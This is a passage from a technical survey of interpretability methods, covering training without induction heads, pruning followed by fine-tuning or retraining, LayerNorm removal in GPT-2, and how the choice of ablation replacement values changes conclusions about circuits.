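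Some components form only through training. An induction head, for example, is an ordinary attention head that has learned to continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's data a record of the token before it. The induction head attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies it. A designer can't leave an induction head out of the architecture, because any other head could learn the same job. The experiment therefore has to change the training to keep the mechanism from forming.

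According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights, improves sharply at the same time. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce much of this ability. When they changed the architecture so that the whole mechanism could form within a single layer, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads can produce in-context learning, but it leaves open whether other kinds of in-context learning could develop without them, which gives researchers a reason to train networks without induction heads.

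Şahin and colleagues tested that by removing the loss terms that reward copying. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The loss skips a token whenever the pair it forms with the previous token has already occurred in the context, because an induction head could predict that token. The model still receives the skipped tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. The rule removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

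Skipping almost a third of the tokens might harm a model for reasons unrelated to copying, so Şahin and colleagues also trained a control that skipped the same number of positions at random. They then tested the models on random tokens repeated in the same order. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model predicted the next token correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the Hapax model 13.3%. By the end of training at step 19,900, the Hapax model could still copy some tokens, but its accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point directed over 80% of their attention to the token that an induction head would copy, compared with one head in the Hapax model.

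The Hapax model was much worse at in-context tasks that depend on copying. When asked to pick the first of three listed words after five worked examples, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, Hapax reduced accuracy on all 28 tasks whose answer is in the prompt.

Tasks that require a new answer held up much better. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, a model should produce "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues used 34 such tasks. In some of them the answers come from a small set of labels, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. They therefore also ran the tests with the right answer excluded from the examples. Average accuracy was, in percent:

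| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34, 1 billion parameters | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
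| All 34, 2.8 billion parameters | 23.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

Neither version of the test is entirely neutral. Copying can earn points when the right answer may be among the examples, but any copied label is wrong when that answer is excluded, which favours a model that repeats less. The fairest evidence comes from the tasks on word forms and meanings and on translation, where the exclusion made almost no difference. The Hapax model did better on both. It formed the past tense of verbs correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and named the capital of a country 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6%. With the answers excluded, both models began to acquire these abilities at about the same point in training.

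The results also cast doubt on a common measure of in-context learning, used by Olsson and colleagues. The measure is the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a context and its loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra text. It jumped early in training in the ordinary model but got worse in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable, so the original measure had mostly reflected copying.

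The main comparison used one seed, so its intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Two more seeds, run on different hardware, gave the same pattern. A stricter version of Hapax also skipped tokens that only resembled an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This made copying even weaker, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. Accuracy may have fallen because this version skipped more than half of all tokens and so lost other useful training signal. The experiments therefore show that these abilities can develop when induction heads are weak and do not appear abruptly, but not that they can develop without any induction heads.

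### Disabling everything except the mechanism

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a model without some of its parts to learn whether an induction head needs them to form. Their model has two attention layers and no MLPs. It reads a list of items, each followed by a label, and must then give the label of one item from the list.

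They proved that, under idealized conditions, training can change this network's weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. Each corresponds to a single number that multiplies a fixed pattern of weights. The conditions include starting with every weight at zero and using the average gradient over all possible data. In practice, only three of the numbers became large:

- the first makes each label attend to the item before it
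- the second makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches
- the third outputs that label

Together these form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero throughout training, the head still formed, slightly sooner than before, so in this small network it does not depend on those numbers. The researchers did not train the network without the head, so the experiment cannot show whether another mechanism would have replaced it.

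### Why a network can need a mechanism that its training did not

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that stage of training, not that the ability developed because the head formed. For example, in the earlier model with two identical inputs, ablating one weight halves the prediction, although a model trained without that weight makes no error. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the remaining error, so both weights stop growing once they have together eliminated it. Similarly, a mechanism that forms early in a language model can remove the training pressure to develop an alternative, leaving the finished model dependent on that mechanism. This may also partly explain why disabling blocks of Tian's DNA network did so much more damage than training without them.

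The Hapax models fit this explanation. Şahin and colleagues found that ablating just the two strongest previous-token heads in the ordinary model brought accuracy close to zero. Ablating such heads did less damage in the Hapax models, which apparently spread the computation over more components.

Adding a mechanism during training can also fail to make a network depend on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on text mixed with snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. The snippets were most frequent at the start of training and gradually disappeared. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation, and each result is an average over three seeds. In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained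 on natural text alone had earlier and stronger induction heads than the model trained with snippets.

Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, they averaged 24.2 with natural text alone. Most snippet mixtures scored about the same or slightly lower, and the best reached 24.3. On simple in-context tasks such as capitalizing words, the largest model did best without snippets. Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer. Scores on these simple tasks fell by 15% to 23% in the models trained on natural text alone, compared with 5% to 15% in those trained with repeated snippets. The results were quite noisy, since ablating random heads in the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. Still, at every size the models trained on natural text alone relied more on their induction heads. One explanation is that the snippets produced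 several heads that could substitute for one another. However, because total computation was fixed, the snippets also displaced natural text, and this alone may have made the models worse.

The formation of a mechanism sometimes affects what a network learns later. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on models that learn to fill in hidden words. These models develop heads that link grammatically related words shortly before they improve on a test of grammar, and suppressing the heads during training delayed the improvement. A mechanism could in principle matter in this way and then fade, so that ablating it at the end of training would not reveal its earlier role. The prefix-matching heads in ordinary language models do peak early and then weaken, which made the Hapax test worthwhile.

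A retrained network that succeeds without a component proves that the architecture and data can do the job without it. Failure is weaker evidence that the component is necessary, because better training settings might have led to success. In either case, the new network may work differently from the original. Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues found that training easily produces substitutes for what they tried to suppress. They first added a penalty for the attention pattern typical of induction heads. This weakened the pattern, but the model still copied by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. They then repeatedly reset the weights of any head that began to act as an induction head. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many such heads as ordinary training.

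## Experiments that remove a component and then fine-tune

Removal with fine-tuning is a compromise between ablation and retraining. The loss gap depends on the learning rate and how long the fine-tuning lasts. After very many steps, the gap is often close to the one from retraining, but it can differ because a network can get stuck near its starting point. Optimal Brain Surgeon can predict the gap for small removals, but the experiments below remove far too much for this method to apply.

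### How quickly the remaining weights take over

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) analysed how training rebuilds an ablated function in a two-layer linear model. The ablated part receives no gradient because its output no longer reaches the loss. The other weights still receive gradients and start to rebuild the function at the first training step.

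A small network of this kind shows what determines the speed. Suppose that each hidden neuron i multiplies an input x by a weight wᵢ, and that the output is the sum of the results, each multiplied by a second weight aᵢ. The target is x, which has variance one. At first only neuron 1 handles x, with a₁w₁ = 1. The other neurons respond to unrelated inputs, so their wᵢ for x are zero but their aᵢ are not. Deleting neuron 1 leaves an error of x. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each remaining wᵢ is −aᵢ, and one step with learning rate η sets wᵢ to ηaᵢ. The network has then restored a share ηS of the function, where

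S = a₂² + a₃² + a₄² + …

If the aᵢ stay fixed, the share still missing after t steps is (1 − ηS)ᵗ. With S = 1, restoring half of the function takes 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 693 at 0.001. A researcher who stopped after 100 steps would conclude from the first run that the network can largely replace neuron 1, and from the second that it can't.

### The dispute over inherited weights

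Engineers who prune a network usually fine-tune what is left. This assumes that the surviving weights are useful enough that fine-tuning them works better than training the same small architecture from scratch. Early tests of this assumption had opposite results.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed attention heads from a transformer that translates English into Russian. The model had 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the English sentence, and 96 in the decoder, which writes the Russian one. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued to train the finished model with a penalty on the number of open gates. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. When they pruned only the encoder, removing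 38 of its 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15.

They then pruned all types of heads, and also trained each of the resulting architectures from random weights. WMT is a standard collection of translated text, and OpenSubtitles contains film subtitles. The BLEU scores were:

| Data | Heads left (of 144) | Pruned from the trained model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 144 | – | 29.6 |
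| WMT | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles | 144 | – | 32.4 |
| OpenSubtitles | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| OpenSubtitles | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| OpenSubtitles | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned model was better in every case, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues concluded that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a network starts with only a few. However, the differences are small, and the pruned models also benefited from all their training before pruning.

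The year before, Liu, Sun and colleagues had found the opposite in image classifiers (*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, 2018). They pruned convolutional networks with several published methods, then compared fine-tuning with two versions of retraining. One version used as many epochs (passes through the training data) as the original network, and the other used about as much computation, which allows more epochs. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a lightly pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.56% accuracy after fine-tuning, 72.77% after retraining for equal epochs and 73.03% after retraining with extra epochs. The intact network scored 73.31%. Results were similar for most of the methods that remove whole filters.

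Liu and colleagues inferred that filter pruning is useful mainly for finding a good architecture, and that the inherited weights contribute little. They noted an exception when they removed individual weights instead of filters, because retraining from scratch then mostly matched fine-tuning on small datasets but fell short on ImageNet.

Their fine-tuning on ImageNet lasted only 20 epochs, though, compared with 90 for the original training, and it used the lowest learning rate from that training. Using a low rate was common practice because it seemed less likely to damage what the network had learned. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, argued that the rate was far too low. Deep networks train well when a small change in the input neither grows nor shrinks much as it passes through the network, a condition called dynamical isometry. Pruning makes such changes shrink,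 so the pruned network is a poor starting point for training. Further training repairs this faster at a higher learning rate.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation on a seven-layer linear network that classifies handwritten digits, after removing 80% of its neurons. The intact network was 92.77% accurate. Accuracy after fine-tuning was, in percent:

| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 |
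|---|---|---|
| 90 epochs | 90.54 | 91.36 |
| 900 epochs | 92.54 | 91.64 |
| 90 epochs, after repairing the weights | 92.77 | 92.79 |

The repair replaced each surviving weight matrix with a related orthogonal one, which does not shrink signals. It removed the advantage of the higher learning rate, as the explanation predicts. Without the repair, the better learning rate depended on the number of epochs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher rate may destroy some of the inherited knowledge, which would matter more when training is long enough for the lower rate to work. However, the results from this small network are not evidence that the inherited weights are valuable. With 90% of the neurons removed, retraining reached 92.76%, while fine-tuning without the repair reached at most 90.44%.

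The evidence for inherited weights comes from larger networks. In a follow-up, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) reported that the result of Liu and colleagues mostly holds with a low learning rate for fine-tuning but fails with a higher one. They also pruned a ResNet-50 with a simple method from 2017 that removes the filters with the smallest weights, then fine-tuned it for 90 epochs with a better schedule. The pruned network reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet and ran 2.31 times as fast as the intact one. That was more accurate than seven of the ten newer methods they listed at a similar or smaller speed-up. Much of the apparent progress in choosing what to remove may therefore have come from better fine-tuning.

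The 2023 paper also spells out what an equal amount of computation means. Suppose that the original network trains for K₁ epochs at a cost of F₁ operations per example, and that the pruned one trains for K₂ epochs at a cost of F₂. A new small network can then train for

K₁(F₁/F₂) + K₂ epochs

For example, if pruning halves the operations, 90 epochs of original training and 20 of fine-tuning pay for 200 epochs of retraining.

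### Removing half of a language model

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a modern language model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it in several ways and fine-tuned the rest on 50 billion more. They also trained each small architecture from scratch, either on the 50 billion fine-tuning tokens or on all 250 billion. To avoid the earlier problem with learning rates, they compared five in short trials for each experiment and kept the one with the lowest loss.

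The intact model had a perplexity of 9.0 on a set of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the perplexities of six of the pruned models before and after retraining.

| What was removed | Just after removal | Fine-tuned, 50 billion tokens | Retrained, 50 billion | Retrained, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of the 32 layers | 364 | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Residual stream channels and MLP neurons | 36,762 | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
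| Attention heads and MLP neurons | 57.0 | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Single weights, 2:4 pattern (Wanda) | 67.1 | 9.15 | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| Single weights, any position (Wanda) | 15.0 | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |
| Single weights, any position (SparseGPT) | 11.9 | 8.44 | 10.47 | 8.59 |

The damage measured by ablation alone, before any fine-tuning, was a poor guide to the final result. The model with channels removed was useless at first, with a perplexity about 100 times that of the model missing half its layers, but after fine-tuning it was the better of the two.

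With equal training on the small model, fine-tuning always beat retraining. When the retrained network also got the 200 billion tokens used to train the original, the result depended on what was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that retraining can match fine-tuning when large structures are removed, but that fine-tuning keeps an advantage when single weights are removed. They suggest that the remaining weights have precise values that are hard to find again, and that a network with a fixed pattern of zeros is hard to train from a random start. Some of their results don't fit this conclusion. The model that had lost attention heads and MLP neurons still did clearly better than its retrained counterpart, while the 2:4 model had a higher perplexity than its own. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

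Training on the same number of tokens also doesn't take the same amount of computation, because the original 8-billion-parameter model needs more per token. By the formula above, a model with half the layers could train on about 425 billion tokens with the computation used by the whole pruning procedure. After 500 billion tokens, the retrained model had a perplexity of 8.46, well below the fine-tuned model's 9.41. Removing layers was therefore a poor use of computation for someone who also had to train the large model, but it makes more sense when the large model already exists.

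The layer experiment also shows how the answer changes with the amount of fine-tuning. To choose the layers, Xu and colleagues skipped each possible run of 16 consecutive layers and removed the run that raised the loss least. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 68.6% to 41.5%, where guessing would score about 34%. It then rose as follows:

| Training tokens after removal | Fine-tuned | Retrained on as many tokens | Difference |
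|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 60.7 | 49.8 | 10.9 |
| 30 billion | 62.6 | 55.5 | 7.1 |
| 50 billion | 64.4 | 60.7 | 3.7 |
| 250 billion | 67.0 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 billion | 68.1 | 67.3 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning on ten billion tokens restored about 70% of the lost accuracy, and most of the inherited advantage over retraining had disappeared by 250 billion. The advantage also shrank as more layers were removed. At 50 billion tokens, it was 1.2 points with eight layers left, 0.7 with four, and gone with two. Models with fewer channels kept much more of the advantage, and were still 5.1 points ahead of retraining with 81% of the parameters removed.

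In the last row of the table, the pruned model had trained on 700 billion tokens and the intact model on 200 billion. Some of the pruned model's recovery therefore comes from extra training, which would have improved the intact model too, so the difference of half a percentage point doesn't show how much the removed half of the layers contributed. Measuring the effect of the removal requires an intact control that gets the same fine-tuning.

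### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used such a control. LayerNorm is the normalization layer in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes the list of numbers x for one token and computes

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the list, and γ and β are learned. Training large transformers without normalization tends to be unstable, but it was unclear whether a finished model needs it. Interpretability researchers would like to do without it, because dividing by σ makes the effect of each component depend on all the others.

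Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens. This keeps the rest of the formula but makes the operation linear. Doing it everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so they removed the divisions one at a time:

- They first fine-tuned the intact model briefly.
- They fixed the scale in front of the first layer's MLP, trained for some steps until the loss settled, and moved on to the next layer.
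- They did the same for the inputs to the attention heads. The inputs that decide where a head attends and those that decide what it copies had separate turns.
- They removed the final normalization, just before the output, last.

The loss usually jumped after each removal and then came down. To keep training stable, a penalty was added that pushes the standard deviations (σ) of different tokens towards a common value, so that a constant becomes a better substitute for σ. An early version without the penalty worked on the smallest model but not on the larger ones. Some runs still failed, most often while the divisions in front of the copied content were being removed.

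The control models had the same number of fine-tuning steps and the same learning rates, but kept LayerNorm. On held-out text from the fine-tuning dataset, the losses were:

| Model | Steps | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
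| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The models without LayerNorm all have a lower loss than the originals because of the fine-tuning, although removing LayerNorm itself raised the loss slightly. Without the control, one would conclude that the removal improves every model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the removal raised the loss by 0.025, which corresponds to a perplexity about 2.6% higher. Longer fine-tuning did not reduce this increase, so it appears to reflect a small lasting benefit of LayerNorm rather than incomplete recovery.

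Removing LayerNorm can cause serious failures on unusual text. On the Pile, a more varied dataset, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. A very small number of sequences caused the high average, and the model's median loss was only slightly higher than the original model's. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm fell to 0.017. LayerNorm may therefore matter mostly as protection against extreme inputs, which would have little effect on the average loss over ordinary text.

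If LayerNorm were ablated outright, the frozen model's collapse would measure how much it depends on LayerNorm, because every later component was trained on inputs of a certain size. The collapse would not mean that predicting text requires the division, since the model can perform almost as well with a constant in its place once the other weights have adapted. The success of fine-tuning also does not mean that LayerNorm was dispensable during training. Baroni and colleagues cite earlier work that trained toy models without normalization, but they expect that approach to work only for small models.

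The adapted network also works differently inside. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first token's vector normally grows to about 3,600, but it stayed between roughly 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm. The original model also has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which adjust how certain the predictions are by changing LayerNorm's σ. Fixing their activations at the average raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the new model, so removing LayerNorm had disabled these neurons too. The new model was overconfident, perhaps partly because these neurons no longer worked.

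### Where a removed function returns

To follow a function as it comes back, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, worked with small language models that they had fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the model again. Performance on all types of names, measured by F1, was:

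| Model | Neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Most responsive half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Most responsive half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's recovery shows that the rest of the network could learn the task from the available data, but not that the missing neurons had been idle, since F1 fell almost to zero without them. The speed of the recovery is only weak evidence that traces of the old ability had survived, because relearning the task took two epochs and learning it originally had taken only three. A better test would compare the pruned model with one that had never learned the task.

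The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did more damage than removing those most responsive to place names, so the ranking did not pick out the neurons that mattered most for the task as a whole. The model also finished above its starting score, probably because the original had stopped training early. The layer experiment had the same problem, and neither experiment included an intact model trained for the extra epochs as a control.

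The new place-name neurons tended to be in earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the most responsive neurons, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer, fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. Some neurons began responding to place names while still responding to some of their earlier words. One that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after two epochs, and by the eighth it responded to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Bronze". Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to related words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose.

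Attention heads can also change function. As Voita and colleagues pruned more of the translation model's encoder heads, some that had only attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its subject. They kept the decoder's weights fixed in this experiment so that functions could not move there. A head that survives such pruning may therefore be important partly because of functions it gained during the pruning, so its role in the pruned model does not reliably show its role in the original.

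A function that returns in a new place can be hard to notice. Fel and colleagues trained models not to use or express certain concepts, and monitored the concepts with probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. They found that a probe can stop detecting a concept because the concept has moved to a different combination of neurons, has left the layer, or is now encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Fitting a new linear probe to the trained network recovered the concept in most of their experiments.

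## Choosing what replaces a component in a frozen network

In a frozen network, the other weights cannot adapt to the value that replaces a disabled component's output. A badly chosen value can therefore do far more damage than losing the component's information would.

### The replacement values

Write A(x) for a component's normal output on an input x, and M(x, a) for the network's output when the value a replaces A(x). Suppose that

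A(x) = 10 + u + v

where u is 0 or 2, v is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The later layers subtract 10 and square the rest, so the intact network outputs 0, 1, 4 or 9. The 10 is the same for every input and carries no information, but the later layers depend on it. Let the loss be the average squared difference between the outputs of the ablated and the intact network.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | Value in the example | Loss |
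|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 9,324.5 |
| Mean | E[A(x′)] | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Resample | A(x′) | 10, 11, 12 or 13 | 24.5 |
| Noise | A(x) + ε | 10 + u + v + ε | 17.0 |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | 10 + u | 6.5 |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(x′))] | 11 | 18.5 |
| Optimal | the constant a* with the lowest loss | 11.87 | 12.25 |

Here x′ is a random input from the same task, E is the average over such inputs, and ε is random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the example. The matched input π(x) resembles x but lacks the information under study. In the example, that information is v, so π(x) has the same u as x but has v = 0.

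Zero ablation makes the later layers compute (0 − 10)² = 100 for every input, although the intact output is never above 9. Any constant a leads to a constant output c = (a − 10)², and the loss is then

12.25 + (c − 3.5)²

where 3.5 is the average of the intact outputs and 12.25 is their variance. The variance is the unavoidable cost of giving every input the same output. The second term is the cost of a badly chosen constant, and it makes up 99.9% of the loss from zero ablation. It disappears when a = 11.87. The mean falls slightly short of this value because the later layers square their input. If they only subtracted 10, the mean would be the best constant.

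### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, started from a question: how well could this trained network have performed a task without the component? They turned it into four requirements:

- The loss compares the ablated network's predictions with those of the intact network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss of the ablated network is then also the ablation loss gap.
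- Only the component's output may change.
- The replacement must be independent of the input, so that it reveals nothing about it.
- Among all replacements that meet these conditions, the right one is the one with the smallest gap.

The last requirement follows from the two kinds of damage that replacing a component's output can do. It deletes information that later layers would have used, and it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The later layers may then treat the input as if it were a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. If two replacements both delete all the information in the component's output and one does more damage, the missing information can't explain the difference.

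Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs, and one component determines which of two labels it gives. Without information from that component, the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component normally produces the inserted value, so realistic values do not prevent spoofing.

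Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet the third requirement. Noise and counterfactual ablation do not, because their replacements still depend on x.

The proof that no input-independent replacement beats the best constant is short. Let ℓ be the loss on a single input, and let

g(a) = E[ℓ(M(x, a), M(x))]

be the gap when the constant a replaces the component's output. The optimal constant a* minimizes g. Now consider any method that draws its replacement R at random, independently of the input. Because of the independence, one can average over the inputs first, with R held fixed, which gives g(R). The method's gap is the average of g(R) over the possible values of R. None of these is below g(a*), so their average can't be either.

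In the example, resampling inserts 10, 11, 12 or 13. Used as constants, these values have gaps of 24.5, 18.5, 12.5 and 42.5. Each gap is above the optimal 12.25, and their average is 24.5. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, which has a lower loss of 6.5 in the example. Its replacement, 10 + u, still passes the value of u to the later layers.

### Finding the constant by gradient descent

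There is no formula for the best constant in a real network, so Li and Janson freeze all the weights and train only the constant. They start from the component's mean output on the task and use gradient descent to reduce the gap. In the example, the gradient at the mean of 11.5 is −7.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves the constant to 11.575, and further steps bring it to 11.87.

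For an attention head, the constant is a list of numbers. When ablating single components, Li and Janson trained a separate list for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. They left the initial padding token unchanged because it is the same in every prompt. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, uses the same procedure with up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples each. Training stops early if the loss on validation data has not improved for 150 steps.

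Gradient descent may miss the best constant, so the measured gap is an upper limit on the gap at the best constant. The best constant also may not be unique, or a value the component would ever output. In the example, a = 8.13 works exactly as well as 11.87, although the component never outputs anything below 10.

### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson compared the replacement values on the IOI task, using GPT-2 Small. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, built its prompts from sentence templates. The two names in a prompt can come in either order, so a model can't solve the task by always choosing the first or always choosing the second. For counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson replaced the names with random ones and kept the rest of the sentence.

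They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

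For the median component, optimal ablation therefore avoided at least two thirds of the damage caused by zero, mean or resample ablation. The proof guarantees that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of these methods, but not that the difference is this large. The methods also ranked components differently. Optimal ablation's ranking agreed most with that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods when suitable matched inputs exist, and zero ablation's agreed least.

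The optimal and counterfactual gaps were similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap was more than eight times the average optimal gap. A few components must account for most of this difference. Counterfactual ablation gives the network at least as much information about the prompt as a constant does, so its larger gap must come from misleading information. The new names are a plausible source, since later heads can process them as if they were in the actual prompt.

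An experiment on factual recall shows the opposite weakness in noise. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a model should answer "Paris". To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts, researchers hide the subject by adding noise to its token vectors, then restore the normal output of one part of the model at a time. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. This fell to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% when Li and Janson replaced the subject with a constant. They had trained the constant to do as little damage as possible, so the higher probability with noise suggests that some information about the subject had survived it. Using the constant also showed more sharply where retrieval happens. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% after noise. Restoring layers in the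 middle of the model recovered less than it did after noise.

### What a well-chosen constant can hide

Optimal ablation does not measure how much the later layers depend on the constant part of a component's output. In the numerical example, the constant 11.87 still supplies the 10 that the later layers need, so the gap of 12.25 does not show that the frozen network would fail without the 10. The method is therefore suitable for measuring what the component conveys about the input, since a fixed bias could supply the 10 equally well, but not for measuring everything that the rest of the network gets from the component.

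Whether a component's output counts as constant also depends on the task used to fit the replacement. Every correct answer in the IOI task is a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" may have almost the same output on every prompt, and both the mean and the optimal constant would preserve that signal. The balance of answers matters too. If a component fully determines the answer to yes-or-no questions and half the answers are "yes", the best constant leaves a gap of 0.69. If 90% are "yes", a constant that signals "90% yes" reduces the gap to 0.33, although the component still fully determines the answer.

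Another problem, which Li and Janson acknowledge, is that training the constants may activate mechanisms the intact network did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely to matter much for complex tasks, because unused duplicates would waste the network's capacity. But later components sometimes take over when an earlier one is missing, so their argument is not very reassuring. The constants must also be retrained for every set of components, which rules out search methods that test thousands of sets one after another.

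A drawback of matched inputs is that anything x and π(x) share passes through the ablation unchanged, as u does in the example. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation for this reason. Swapping activations within pairs does not reveal an essential part of a circuit if that part has the same activation on both inputs of each pair. In the paper's early experiments, swapping made it easier for circuits to score well, but the circuits were less satisfying on inspection.

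Many behaviours also have no good matched input. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so the vector for "city" replaces the one for "in".

Replacing a component's value with its value on a paired input is a stronger intervention than deleting it, even when the two inputs are perfectly matched. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs pairs in which swapping any one of the relevant components reverses the decision, while deleting any one of them does not. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of three terms is positive. The terms are 3, 3 and −1 on one input, and −3, −3 and 1 on its partner. Deleting the first term leaves a sum of 2, so the answer is still "yes". Swapping in the partner's value gives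 −3 + 3 − 1 = −1, so the answer becomes "no". A researcher testing the two large terms one at a time would conclude that each is decisive if they swapped values, but that neither is necessary if they deleted them.

### How the choice changes conclusions about circuits

The replacement value matters even more when researchers test a circuit, because they usually ablate everything outside it. If the circuit alone behaves like the full network, they call it faithful. For the IOI task a common score is

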